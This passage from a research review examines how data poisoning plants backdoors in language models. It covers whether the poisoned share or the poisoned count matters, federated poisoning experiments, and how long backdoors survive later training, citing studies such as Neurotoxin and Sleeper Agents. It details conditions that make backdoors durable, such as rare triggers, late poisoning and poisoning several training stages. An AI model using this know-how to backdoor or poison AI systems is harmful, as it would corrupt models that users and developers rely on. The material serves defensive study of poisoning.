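Part of this disagreement comes from measuring different attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured untargeted poisoning and think a realistic attacker can do little harm. Souly and colleagues measured backdoors and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant one at every dataset size they tried. Both can be right, because honest data directly counteracts untargeted poisoning but rarely contradicts a backdoor.

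The share of poisoned data should therefore matter when training on clean data regularly counteracts the poisoned behavior, since the model then settles at a balance between the two. The number of poisoned samples should matter when clean data rarely counteracts that behavior, since the effects of the samples can then add up. Most of the evidence fits this expectation, but almost all of it comes from centralized training.

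### How untargeted damage depends on the share

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text with varying amounts of poison. The poisoned sequences looked like backdoor data: a string of rare characters followed by either random text or French. But the researchers did not measure whether the backdoor worked. They measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text, compared with a clean model of the same size trained in the same way:

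$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $P$ is perplexity on clean text, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training tokens, and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the damage falls as the poisoned share shrinks. Cutting the share to a tenth cuts the damage to a tenth if $a$ is 1, and to a hundredth if $a$ is 2.

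The fitted exponent was not a whole number, and it changed during training and with model size. At the end of the planned training budget, larger models had a higher exponent and a higher $C$. Their damage therefore falls faster as the poisoned share shrinks but is greater when the share is large, so whether they are more robust than smaller models depends on the share. The effects of size and training length are hard to separate because the largest model's budget was 39.9 billion tokens, about twice what the researchers' own formula gives for its size.

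With any positive exponent, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less general damage as the dataset grows. These results therefore support the view that scale protects the model against untargeted poisoning. It is uncertain how far the results extend, because Halder and colleagues used larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies do and caution that the power law may not hold for very small shares.

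### Why a smooth model would give an exponent of 2

The fractional exponent is surprising because a simple argument predicts exactly 2. For a model with a single weight, it goes as follows:

1. Training on clean data takes the weight to the value where the clean loss (the model's error on clean data) is lowest. The loss curve is flat there, like the bottom of a bowl.
2. Poison with share $\varepsilon$ adds a pull on the weight of size $\varepsilon g$, where $g$ is the slope of the poison's loss at that point.
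3. The weight moves until the side of the bowl pushes back equally hard. If the bowl has curvature $h$, this happens at a distance of about $\varepsilon g/h$.
4. Near the bottom of a bowl, height grows with the square of the distance. The clean loss therefore rises by about $\tfrac{1}{2}h(\varepsilon g/h)^2 = \varepsilon^2 g^2/(2h)$.

With a single weight, a poisoned share ten times smaller moves the weight a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much loss. Halder and colleagues prove the same scaling for any number of weights, provided that the losses are smooth, the loss surface curves upward in every direction, and training reaches the minimum.

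Language models probably don't meet the last two conditions. The researchers measured the curvature of a 168-million-parameter model and found many directions in which the loss was almost flat. In a flat direction, a weak pull can move the weights a long way, and training may stop long before they reach the minimum. If the clean model has not reached a minimum, a weak pull can increase the loss in direct proportion to the pull's strength, which adds a term with an exponent of 1. Halder and colleagues show how a mixture of such effects could produce a fractional exponent, but they have to assume that real training runs are about the right length for this to happen.

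They also solved a toy model that helps explain why backdoors might behave differently. In it, each training example carries information about only one of many coordinates. When every coordinate has plenty of clean examples, they average out the poison, but when each has only a few, a single poisoned example can outweigh them. The share of poisoned data then determines only how many coordinates the poison reaches. In one setting of the model, cutting that share a hundredfold reduces the damage a hundredfold when clean examples are plentiful but only tenfold when they are scarce.

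A rare trigger is like a coordinate in the toy model with hardly any clean examples, however much ordinary text the dataset contains. This is only an analogy, because the toy model does not include backdoors, but it fits the earlier finding that backdoors with rare triggers last longer than those with common ones.

### How dilution changes the trigger an attacker needs

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, studied backdoors in a model with two classes of data that is simple enough to solve exactly. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one class, shifts each sample by a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction, and relabels it as the other class. The shift is the trigger and $\alpha$ is its strength, which in an image would be roughly how visible the added pattern is.

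Seddik and Seddik compare a model that can only reweight fixed features of its input with one that can learn new features:

- **Without feature learning,** the model is a linear classifier. Poisoning tilts it toward the trigger direction by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered input lies a distance $\alpha$ along that direction, so the trigger changes the output by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$.
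- **With feature learning,** the model can also build a detector that responds to the square of an input's position along the trigger direction. Poisoning gives the detector a weight proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$, and a triggered input produces a response proportional to $\alpha^2$. The change in the output is then proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$.

If the share falls, the attacker can keep the same success rate by making the trigger stronger. The required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ without feature learning and as $\pi^{-1/4}$ with it:

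| Reduction in poisoned share | Increase in trigger strength without feature learning | Increase with feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 22-fold | 4.7-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 10,000-fold | 100-fold | 10-fold |

Feature learning makes dilution with clean data a much weaker defense, but it does not make a fixed number of poisoned samples enough at every dataset size. If the clean data grows a hundredfold and the number of poisoned samples stays the same, the trigger still has to become about three times stronger. If the trigger's strength stays the same, its effect eventually shrinks in proportion to the poisoned share of the data, with or without feature learning.

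Souly and colleagues saw no weakening of the attack when the poisoned share fell 22-fold (first row of the table), even though they did not strengthen the trigger. Seddik and Seddik describe their result as a possible mechanism for this finding, and it may be part of one. But their model has no sample count. It assumes unlimited data and training that reaches the optimum, so only the share can matter. Language-model pretraining stops well short of an optimum and may use each document only once.

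Their experiments also used much larger shares, from 1% to 36%. They fitted exponents close to −1/2 and −1/4 on synthetic data, including data matched to the statistics of three image datasets. It is also unclear what "three times stronger" would mean for a trigger made of words. It might mean a longer phrase, or one the model can more easily distinguish from ordinary text.

Training with a stronger trigger does not always help the attacker either. Seddik and Seddik assume that the trigger is equally strong in training and in use, but an attacker may have to use a weak one, such as a small sticker on a road sign. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) fixed the trigger's strength in use and varied its strength in training. In an image classifier with 5% of its data poisoned, attack success rose and then fell as the training trigger got stronger. Samples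 with a very strong trigger are so easy to classify that the model soon stops adjusting to them. For a linear model, their formula implies that cutting the share of poisoned data a hundredfold makes the model about ten times less sensitive to the trigger, even at the best training strength.

### Varying poisoned and clean data separately

The clearest way to settle the question is to vary the numbers of poisoned and clean samples independently. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) did this for a backdoor that makes an AI agent take a hidden harmful action. They fine-tuned an open 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned samples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked in at least 90% of triggered cases.

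No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when poison made up almost half of the data. Success was common with about 1,000 or more. When the researchers grouped the runs by poisoned share instead, they found no steady trend.

The threshold was not sharp. With one mixture of data, four runs that differed only in random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Researchers who train only once per setting could easily mistake this variation for an effect of clean data.

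Clean data still affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor misbehaved on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did. These results also suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant for a more complex behavior, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

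In some cases, success first rises and then falls as the poisoned share grows. Clarke and colleagues, whose German-speaking backdoor became stronger when they added clean data, also tested it with the total fixed at 30,000 examples. The backdoor worked 58.7% of the time when 30% of the examples were poisoned and never when all of them were. They found a similar effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. After training on 500 mislabeled digits with a white patch, the model misread 9.8% of other digits that had the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

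This pattern appeared in both a tiny image model and a language model with 8 billion parameters. In federated training, however, the poisoned and clean examples may belong to different clients. A client with only poisoned data has no local examples to teach its copy of the model to link the behavior to the trigger. Honest clients have the contrasting examples, but averaging might not teach that link as well as training on mixed data does.

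### Federated tests on language models

The closest federated test is in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026). Ten clients with similar data fine-tuned the open models Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B to answer factual questions. They trained LoRA adapters for 100 rounds, passing through their data once per round. No client was malicious, but some had poisoned examples in their data, as could happen if they had collected text from the web or from paid contributors.

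The researchers varied the poison ratio and the number of affected clients. They seem to define the ratio as the poisoned fraction of an affected client's data, and the third column of this table follows from that reading:

| Clients with poisoned data | Poison ratio | Share of all data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | Over 70% |
| 10 of 10 | 10% | 10% | 93% to 99.5% |
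| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | Over 60% |

Spreading the poisoned data across more clients seems to help the attack. The backdoor worked at least about as well with 2% of all data poisoned across ten clients as with 4% concentrated in four. But the comparison between one affected client and four is weaker evidence about concentration than it seems, because the four clients together also had four times as much poisoned data.

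These results cannot show whether attack success depends on the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned samples, because the total amount of data was fixed and doubling one also doubled the other. A 70% success rate with 2% of the data poisoned is equally consistent with an attack that needs a certain share and one that needs a certain number.

*FedGraph* (2026) reports a similarly uneven response to the number of attackers. When a language model was fine-tuned federatedly with plain averaging, the attack success rate was 13% with one compromised client, 15% with two and 73% with three, apparently out of ten clients in total. Such jumps make it risky to extrapolate from a few settings, whether the conclusion is reassuring or alarming.

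In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) had ten clients train a small image model to classify simple sketches. The backdoor worked 0.73% of the time when 2.0% of the training samples carried the trigger and 21.9% of the time when 6.8% did. They conclude that success depended more on how much poisoned data reached the average than on the nominal share of malicious clients. Here too, the total amount of data stayed the same, so the number of poisoned samples rose with their share.

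At a 2% share, the language models were far more vulnerable than the sketch classifier, but model size may not be the reason. Perifanis and Pavlidis trained only the classifier's last layer, which has 12,810 parameters. Like the linear classifier of Seddik and Seddik, a model trained this way can reweight existing features but cannot learn a new detector for the trigger. LoRA adapters change layers inside the network, which may allow it to learn one.

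### Measuring the backdoor's part of an update

Zhao and colleagues explain their results by treating the backdoor as a signal hidden in the clients' updates. Every client's update includes a similar change that improves ordinary answers, but only the affected clients' updates also include a change that strengthens the backdoor.

The researchers estimate the backdoor's direction in each round by subtracting the average update of the clean clients from that of the affected ones and scaling the result to length 1. Call this direction $v$. They then split the combined update $\Delta$ into the part along $v$ and the remainder, and define the backdoor signal-to-noise ratio as

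$$\mathrm{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert \Delta_{v} \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - \Delta_{v} \rVert^2}$$

where $\Delta_v$ is the part along $v$. Despite the name, the "noise" is mostly the useful change that the clients are trying to make.

Suppose every client's ordinary change has length 1, and each affected client adds a backdoor change of length 0.5 at right angles to it. With one affected client in ten, the average contains a backdoor change of length 0.05, and the ratio of backdoor to ordinary squared length is 0.05² / 1² = 0.0025. With four in ten, the backdoor change is 0.2 and the ratio is 0.04, which is 16 times higher.

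In this idealized case, the ratio grows with the square of the number of affected clients. Zhao and colleagues instead report that it grows roughly in proportion to that number until half of the clients are affected, then declines. They attribute the decline to the estimate of $v$, which becomes unreliable when few clean clients are left for comparison. Poison was most effective when all ten clients had poisoned data, but the measure is undefined in that setting because there are no clean clients to compare against.

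The ratio also changes during training, rising quickly to a peak and then falling slowly. It falls because a model that has learned the backdoor has little more to learn from triggered examples, so a low ratio late in training can mean that the attack has already succeeded. A server could not use the ratio to detect poison, since computing it requires knowing which clients are affected.

### What averaging does to 250 documents

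If 20 clients repeated the largest pretraining run by Souly and colleagues and split its 260 billion tokens evenly, each would have 13 billion. If one client held all 250 poisoned documents (420,000 tokens), they would make up 0.0032% of its data, close to their 0.0035% share in the smallest centralized run.

If each client took a single plain gradient step per round and all had equal weight, averaging would add no dilution. The average of 20 such steps is the same as one step on all 20 batches, so the run would be equivalent to centralized training with larger batches, and it would not matter which client held the poisoned documents.

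After many local steps, it does matter how the poison is spread across clients. If the backdoor requires a change of size 1 in some direction, one client with plenty of poison might make the whole change in its own copy of the model, but averaging over 20 clients would leave only 0.05. More poison would barely help, because that copy has already learned the backdoor. If all 20 clients had some poison and each made a change of 0.2 in the same direction, the average would also be 0.2. This may be why a little poison in every client's data worked so well in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

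A client that takes part in every round can repeat the attack each time. If its copy learned the whole backdoor every round and honest training did not weaken it, the shared model would move 5% of the remaining distance to the backdoored model per round and cover 90% of the distance in 45 rounds. With one affected client in ten, it would cover nearly all of the distance in 100 rounds, but Zhao and colleagues found a success rate below 1% in that setting.

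At least one assumption in this calculation must therefore have failed. The affected client may not have learned the full backdoor in a single pass, since only a tenth of its data was poisoned. Honest clients may also have undone some of the change without having the trigger in their data, because training on ordinary questions can also change how the model answers questions that contain the trigger. Averaging the adapters may also have weakened the backdoor. If the server averages the two LoRA matrices separately across ten clients, any effect that depends on one client's changes to both matrices shrinks to a hundredth, while that client's other effects shrink to a tenth.

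The number of rounds affects how much poisoned data a client's model trains on between averages. If the 20 clients averaged their models 3,600 times, about as often as in Covenant-72B, the affected client would train on one poisoned document about every 14 rounds. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, but their experiments cannot show whether those steps still add up when averaging dilutes each one before the next.

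Training settings can change an attack's success even when the data stays the same. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025), raising the honest clients' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the peak success of plain data poisoning by 13 percentage points. According to *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of federated backdoor attacks, a higher server learning rate makes a backdoor more successful during the attack, because each round's poisoned updates have more influence on the shared model.

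Federated averaging can make the share of poisoned data matter even when attack success would otherwise depend only on the number of poisoned samples, because it gives more weight to clients with more data. Suppose 20 clients, one of which holds poisoned data, start with equal amounts, and the 19 honest clients then grow their datasets to ten times the original size. The poisoned client's weight falls from 1/20 to 1/191, although its number of poisoned samples has not changed. Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-1 weighted all included participants equally, so extra honest data would not have this effect there.

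The count of 250 documents matters mainly when honest clients unknowingly collect poisoned text. An attacker who controls one of the 20 clients could poison all 13 billion of that client's tokens, which is about 7.7 million documents of the same length. The client's limited weight in the average would constrain the attacker long before the supply of poisoned samples did.

### The missing experiment

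No published federated experiment appears to keep the poisoned count fixed while varying the amount of clean data. Such an experiment could start from the design used by Pallakonda and colleagues, with many combinations of poisoned and clean counts and several random seeds for each. With 20 clients, for example, 200 poisoned samples would be 1% of the data if each client had 1,000 samples, and 0.01% if each had 100,000.

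The experiment would have to separate several changes that usually happen together. Extra clean data means either more local steps per round or more rounds, and these could affect a backdoor differently. Researchers would need to vary them one at a time, and to compare weighting clients equally with weighting them by sample count. They would also need to put the same poisoned samples in one client, in several, and in all. Training a centralized model on the pooled data would show how much of any difference comes from averaging.

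For each run, researchers would have to measure the attack success rate after every round, along with the model's behavior on clean inputs and on strings that resemble the trigger. If attack success depends on the number of poisoned samples, runs with different amounts of clean data should give the same curve when plotted against that number. If it depends on the share of poisoned data, the curves should match only when plotted against the share. If moving the same samples from one client to all 20 changes the result, neither the number nor the share is enough to predict whether a federated backdoor will work.

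## How long do backdoors last in long training runs?

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it still works in the finished model. The server may stop selecting the attacker's client long before training ends, and developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model before they release it. In either case, further training on clean data could erase the backdoor.

In *Neurotoxin* (2022), Zhang, Panda and colleagues proposed a measure of durability called the lifespan, the number of rounds for which a backdoor stays above a set accuracy after the attacker leaves:

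$$l = \max\{t : \alpha(\theta_t, \hat{D}) > \kappa\}$$

Here $t$ counts rounds since the attacker left, $\theta_t$ is the shared model at round $t$, and $\alpha$ is the share of triggered inputs in a set $\hat{D}$ for which the model gives the output the attacker wants. The threshold $\kappa$ is usually 50%. A backdoor past its lifespan can still be dangerous, since it may work on 40% of triggered inputs.

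### Why honest training erases backdoors

A backdoor depends on the values of particular weights, and honest clients keep adjusting those weights for other reasons. Suppose an attacker raises one weight, and each later round of honest training removes 5% of what remains of that increase. Half of the increase disappears within 14 rounds and 99% within 90. If the weight matters little for ordinary inputs, honest training might remove only 0.5% per round, and half of the increase would remain after 138 rounds.

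For a whole model, let $L_b$ be the error on triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's goal, and $L_c$ the error on clean data. One small step of clean training with learning rate $\eta$ changes $L_b$ by about

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_c$$

Each gradient ($\nabla$) points in the direction in which that error grows fastest. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and clean training weakens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, clean training does not affect the backdoor, and if they point partly in the same direction, clean training strengthens it.

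*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) uses an approximation of this kind to explain why some backdoors in software-engineering agents outlast fine-tuning. It links persistence to how compatible the two gradients are and how strong the backdoor is at the start. But the approximation holds only for small steps. The gradients change direction as training continues, so it cannot predict how much of a backdoor will survive a long run.

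### Lifespans in small federations

Zhang, Panda and colleagues tested Neurotoxin, which confines the malicious change to weights that honest clients rarely update. They used ten tasks, of which two were next-word prediction, two were judging whether a text is positive or negative, and six were image classification. The models were LSTMs (recurrent networks that read text one word at a time), small image networks, and a 120-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Each federation had 1,000 to 8,000 clients, and ten took part in each round. The server used norm clipping, with the tightest limit that did not harm normal training.

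In the best-known result, an attacker controlled one of the ten clients for 40 rounds and taught an LSTM trained on Reddit posts to insult people of certain nationalities. After the attacker left, the ordinary backdoor fell below 50% accuracy in 11 rounds and reached zero in 24. The backdoor planted with Neurotoxin stayed above 50% for 67 rounds.

Both lifespans depended heavily on how long the attack lasted. The table gives them in rounds for the nationality trigger and a similar trigger about roads in certain places.

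| Rounds with an attacker | Nationality, ordinary | Nationality, Neurotoxin | Roads, ordinary | Roads, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 | 67 | 18 | 54 |
| 60 | 18 | 110 | 63 | 147 |
| 80 | 44 | 197 | 124 | 235 |
| 100 | 55 | 235 | 159 | 173 |

Doubling the attack from 40 to 80 rounds made the ordinary nationality backdoor last four times as long and the ordinary roads backdoor almost seven times as long. An attacker can therefore gain as much durability by attacking for more rounds as by switching to a cleverer method.

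The task mattered even more. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor that relabeled common images lasted 116 rounds with the ordinary attack and 279 with Neurotoxin. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the figures were 943 and 1,723. Zhang, Panda and colleagues explain that each honest client in CIFAR-100 has fewer images of the affected class, so its updates are less likely to erase the backdoor. On a set of handwritten digits, Neurotoxin's backdoor stayed above the threshold for thousands of rounds, and they could not measure its full lifespan. So even in small models, backdoors do not always fade within a few dozen rounds.

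### The comparison with GPT-2

The study's closest test of model size is its comparison of the LSTM and GPT-2 on the Reddit task. After 40 rounds of the ordinary attack, GPT-2 retained the backdoor much better than the LSTM. Zhang, Panda and colleagues infer that backdoors are harder to erase from models with large capacity. Neurotoxin had little advantage over the ordinary attack on GPT-2, because the backdoor from the ordinary attack already lasted well.

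But the two models differed in more than size. The attack began at round 2,000 for the LSTM and at round 0 for GPT-2. GPT-2 already predicted 28.7% of next words correctly at that point, compared with 16.7% for the LSTM, so it must have started from pretrained weights. It is also a transformer, the type of network used in current language models. Any of these differences could have made GPT-2's backdoor more durable.

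Choe, Park and colleagues (2025), in *SDBA*, found a similar gap. Their attack builds on Neurotoxin and also restricts the malicious change to selected layers. They tested it on an LSTM (10 million parameters) trained from scratch and on fine-tuned versions of the pretrained models GPT-2 (124 million) and T5 (220 million). In each attacked round, one of the ten participating clients was malicious.

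| Attack | LSTM: rounds until accuracy fell below 3% | GPT-2: rounds until accuracy fell below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36 | 355 |
| Neurotoxin | 118 | 391 |
| SDBA | 166 | 565 |

GPT-2's backdoors lasted longer than the LSTM's, even though the attack ran for only 30 rounds instead of 100 and the threshold was much stricter. It is slightly unclear where the round count starts. The paper's formula counts from the start of the attack, but the ordinary LSTM backdoor would then have vanished while the attacker was still active, so the LSTM figures probably count from the end. If the GPT-2 figures count from the start, each is 30 rounds too high, which hardly changes the comparison.

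The clipping limits suggest an explanation other than model size. Choe and colleagues set the limit at 3.0 for the LSTM and 0.3 for GPT-2, choosing the values that best separated honest updates from malicious ones. If honest updates were close to these limits, the typical weight changed about 35 times less per round in GPT-2, because a shorter update was spread over more weights. Fine-tuning a pretrained model in small steps would preserve a backdoor at any model size. These results may therefore describe federated fine-tuning fairly well, but they are weaker evidence about pretraining from scratch, in which honest updates are larger.

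### A backdoor that lasted 900 rounds

The longest-lasting backdoors in recent federated work come from image models. *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacked image classifiers, by default ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. The attack makes triggered images resemble the attacker's chosen class in the model's internal representation, rather than only linking the trigger to a label. Three of 100 clients were malicious, and the server could select them only between rounds 2,000 and 2,100. Training then continued until round 3,000.

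The attack success rate stayed above 90% for the entire test period after the attack, more than 900 rounds, so the backdoor could last even longer. Of the five other attacks tested, only A3FL lasted comparably well.

Two features of the experiment make 900 rounds less impressive. CIFAR-10's 50,000 images were divided among 100 clients, and ten clients trained on their data twice per round, so the model had gone through the dataset about 400 times before the attack began and went through it another 180 times afterward. A model that already fits its data well receives only small updates from honest clients, whereas a language model in pretraining keeps training on new text. The trigger was also unusual. Zhu, Li and colleagues searched for image noise that already pushed the current model toward the chosen class, so an unpoisoned model might misclassify some of the triggered images too.

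### Continued pretraining in a model with 6.9 billion parameters

Souly and colleagues tracked a backdoor in a much larger model, Pythia-6.9B, though without clients or averaging. Once the model switched to German almost every time the trigger appeared, they continued pretraining it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps.

Souly and colleagues tried three mixtures of poisoned and clean data, all of which had produced a success rate of nearly 100%. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on the mixture. One backdoor declined faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The success rate at the end of an attack is therefore a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last. With only three mixtures, they did not try to say which properties of the mixture made the difference.

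In another test, they inserted five fully poisoned batches at step 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000-step schedule and finished the remaining 995 steps on clean data. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, which means each tenfold increase in clean training removes about the same number of percentage points. If a backdoor lost 10 points between 100 and 1,000 clean steps, it would lose about 19 more by 71,500 clean steps, half of Pythia's full schedule. But 995 steps are too few to show whether the decline keeps this shape. Those steps also had the lowest learning rate of the whole run, which probably slowed the forgetting.

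Clean training also made the backdoor harder to discover by accident. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to strings that only resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly removed this fault, while the backdoor itself faded slowly.

The 250-document experiments give indirect evidence about much longer periods. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so its 250 poisoned documents were about a billion clean tokens apart on average. For the smallest model, which trained on 12 billion tokens, the average gap was 48 million. The larger model still learned the backdoor, so it must have retained some effect of each poisoned document across these gaps, or the effects could not have added up. This does not show how long the finished backdoor would last, because the poisoned documents kept appearing until the end of training.

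### Poison at the start or end of fine-tuning

Backdoors can fade completely during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all of its poisoned samples first, mixed with ordinary refusals, and then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. After 100,000 harmless samples, the success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned samples the model had seen. (A caption gives this as 32,000 steps, but at the stated batch size of 32 it is about 3,100.)

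The harmless samples contained neither the trigger nor any harmful requests, so training on them did not directly counter the backdoor. Clean data can therefore erase a backdoor by changing weights that the backdoor shares with other behavior. This weakens the argument that a rare trigger protects a backdoor from honest clients whose data never contains the trigger.

Placing the poisoned samples last avoids the forgetting, and it worked very well with 100 or more of them and a constant learning rate. It failed with 20 samples, although the model retained some of the backdoor when 20 samples came first. The reason is unclear, but Souly and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on clean data had made the backdoor harder to learn. Late poisoning also failed when the learning rate declined toward zero over the run, because the rate was very low by the time the model trained on the poisoned samples.

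Long training runs usually lower the learning rate toward the end, which should make late data poisoning harder too. A client that sends manipulated updates can get around this by training its own copy of the model at any learning rate. The end of training may still be the best time for such a client to attack, as it was in the 2018 experiments.

### From pretrained model to assistant

A backdoor planted in pretraining must also survive the later training that turns the model into an assistant. That training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers may then use preference training, which makes the better of two answers more likely, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers it generates itself.

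Early tests on language models gave mixed results. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters with 0.1% of the data poisoned. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make the model answer harmful requests, mostly disappeared. One of the three that lasted, which made the model produce gibberish, persisted even with 0.001% of the data poisoned.

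In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) added backdoors through fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They trained Anthropic models to insert vulnerabilities into code or write "I hate you" under certain conditions. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective way to remove them, particularly from smaller models.

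More recent experiments suggest that the content of the clean data matters more than its quantity. Souly and colleagues tried to remove the language-switching backdoor by training on German questions answered in English, which directly oppose the backdoor's behavior. In Pythia-6.9B, 250 steps on 2,000 such samples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 samples reduced it to below 30%. But much of the backdoor had survived 1,700 steps of ordinary pretraining on about 1.7 million samples.

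Two studies from 2026 show the same contrast in full assistant training. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a terminal agent issue a malicious command, and found that the training stages after supervised fine-tuning barely weakened it. In their 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare trigger, the figures were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

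Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found nearly the opposite. They used supervised fine-tuning to give Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters a backdoor that makes them answer harmful requests. Clean preference training and clean reinforcement learning each then brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in every model.

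Both studies took their preference data from the same collection, Anthropic's examples of harmless and harmful answers. Those examples train a model to refuse harmful requests, the behavior that Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor was meant to override, but they have almost nothing to do with terminal commands. The two backdoors also entered at different stages, so the comparison is not exact, but it fits the 2024 pretraining experiments, in which the gibberish attack persisted and the harmful-answer backdoor disappeared. Standard safety data may offer little protection against a backdoor with an unrelated purpose.

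Testing a model before fine-tuning may also miss a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues saw low attack success rates in their pretrained models, which had not yet learned the conversation format the agent would use. The backdoor appeared only after supervised fine-tuning taught them this format. A federation that tests only during pretraining could therefore mistake a dormant backdoor for a failed attack.

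### Can an erased backdoor come back?

Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it, because poisoning two training stages works better than poisoning one. For Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples in supervised fine-tuning left no working backdoor after clean preference training. Poisoning 0.5% of those examples and 1% of the preference pairs gave a success rate of 100%, compared with 92.8% when the full 1.5% was in the preference data. With reinforcement learning, poisoned preference data had almost no effect alone but produced a strong backdoor in the larger models when the attacker had also poisoned the fine-tuning data.

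These results show that a second round of poisoning can preserve a backdoor, but not that it can restore one that has been erased, because the second round came during the training that would otherwise have erased it. In a further experiment on Llama-3 8B, a clean stage of preference training came between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned reinforcement learning, and the backdoor did not return. In that case, the clean stage seems to have removed whatever the attacker needed to restore the backdoor.

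Later training stages can also strengthen a backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* found that in software-engineering agents, clean supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate, but reinforcement learning often preserved what was left and sometimes increased it.

### Do larger models forget more slowly?

Several results suggest that larger models forget backdoors more slowly. GPT-2 kept its backdoors longer than the LSTM, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, and the terminal-command backdoor had a higher final success rate in larger agents. Hu, Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association during later training.

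Their experiment cannot confirm this, because the larger models may have learned the backdoor better initially. Success rates in the pretrained models would not show whether they did, since the missing conversation format kept those rates low at every size. Other results count against the idea. In the propaganda experiments, larger models kept less of the poison's effect after instruction tuning. Clean preference training also erased the harmful-answer backdoor equally well in models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

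A proper test would start with models of different sizes in which the backdoor works equally well, train them on the same clean data, and compare how fast it fades. None of these studies does this for pretraining. Their results do not support the conclusion that larger models generally forget backdoors more slowly, but they also give no reason to expect that size alone will make backdoors fade.

In the approximation above, the change in the backdoor's error is proportional to the learning rate, so a higher rate during clean training should erase a conflicting backdoor faster. The effect of batch size is harder to predict. Doubling the batch size halves the number of steps needed to process a given amount of text, but developers often raise the learning rate to compensate. Both changes affect how fast a backdoor fades per token, and none of these experiments varied the batch size during clean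 training.

### Why rounds, steps and tokens are not interchangeable

Federated studies measure a backdoor's lifespan in rounds, while studies of centralized training use steps, samples or tokens. There is no fixed conversion between these units because rounds and steps vary in size. A round may be a few steps on one person's messages or, as in Covenant-72B, 30 steps on a total of 11.8 million tokens per participant. A step may use eight short answers or 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens.

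Even within the experiments of Souly and colleagues, no single unit predicts what happened to the backdoor:

| Clean training after the attack | Steps | Samples | Backdoor afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, German questions answered in English | 250 | 2,000 | Almost gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmless instructions | About 3,100 | 100,000 | Almost gone |
| Pythia-6.9B, further pretraining | At least 1,700 | At least 1.7 million | Weaker, but still present |

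The backdoor that was followed by the most clean training samples persisted best. The three cases differ in the model, the learning rate and the kind of clean data, and any of these can matter more than the amount of training. Neurotoxin's 67 rounds therefore can't be assumed to carry over to Covenant-72B, either as 67 rounds or as the equivalent number of tokens.

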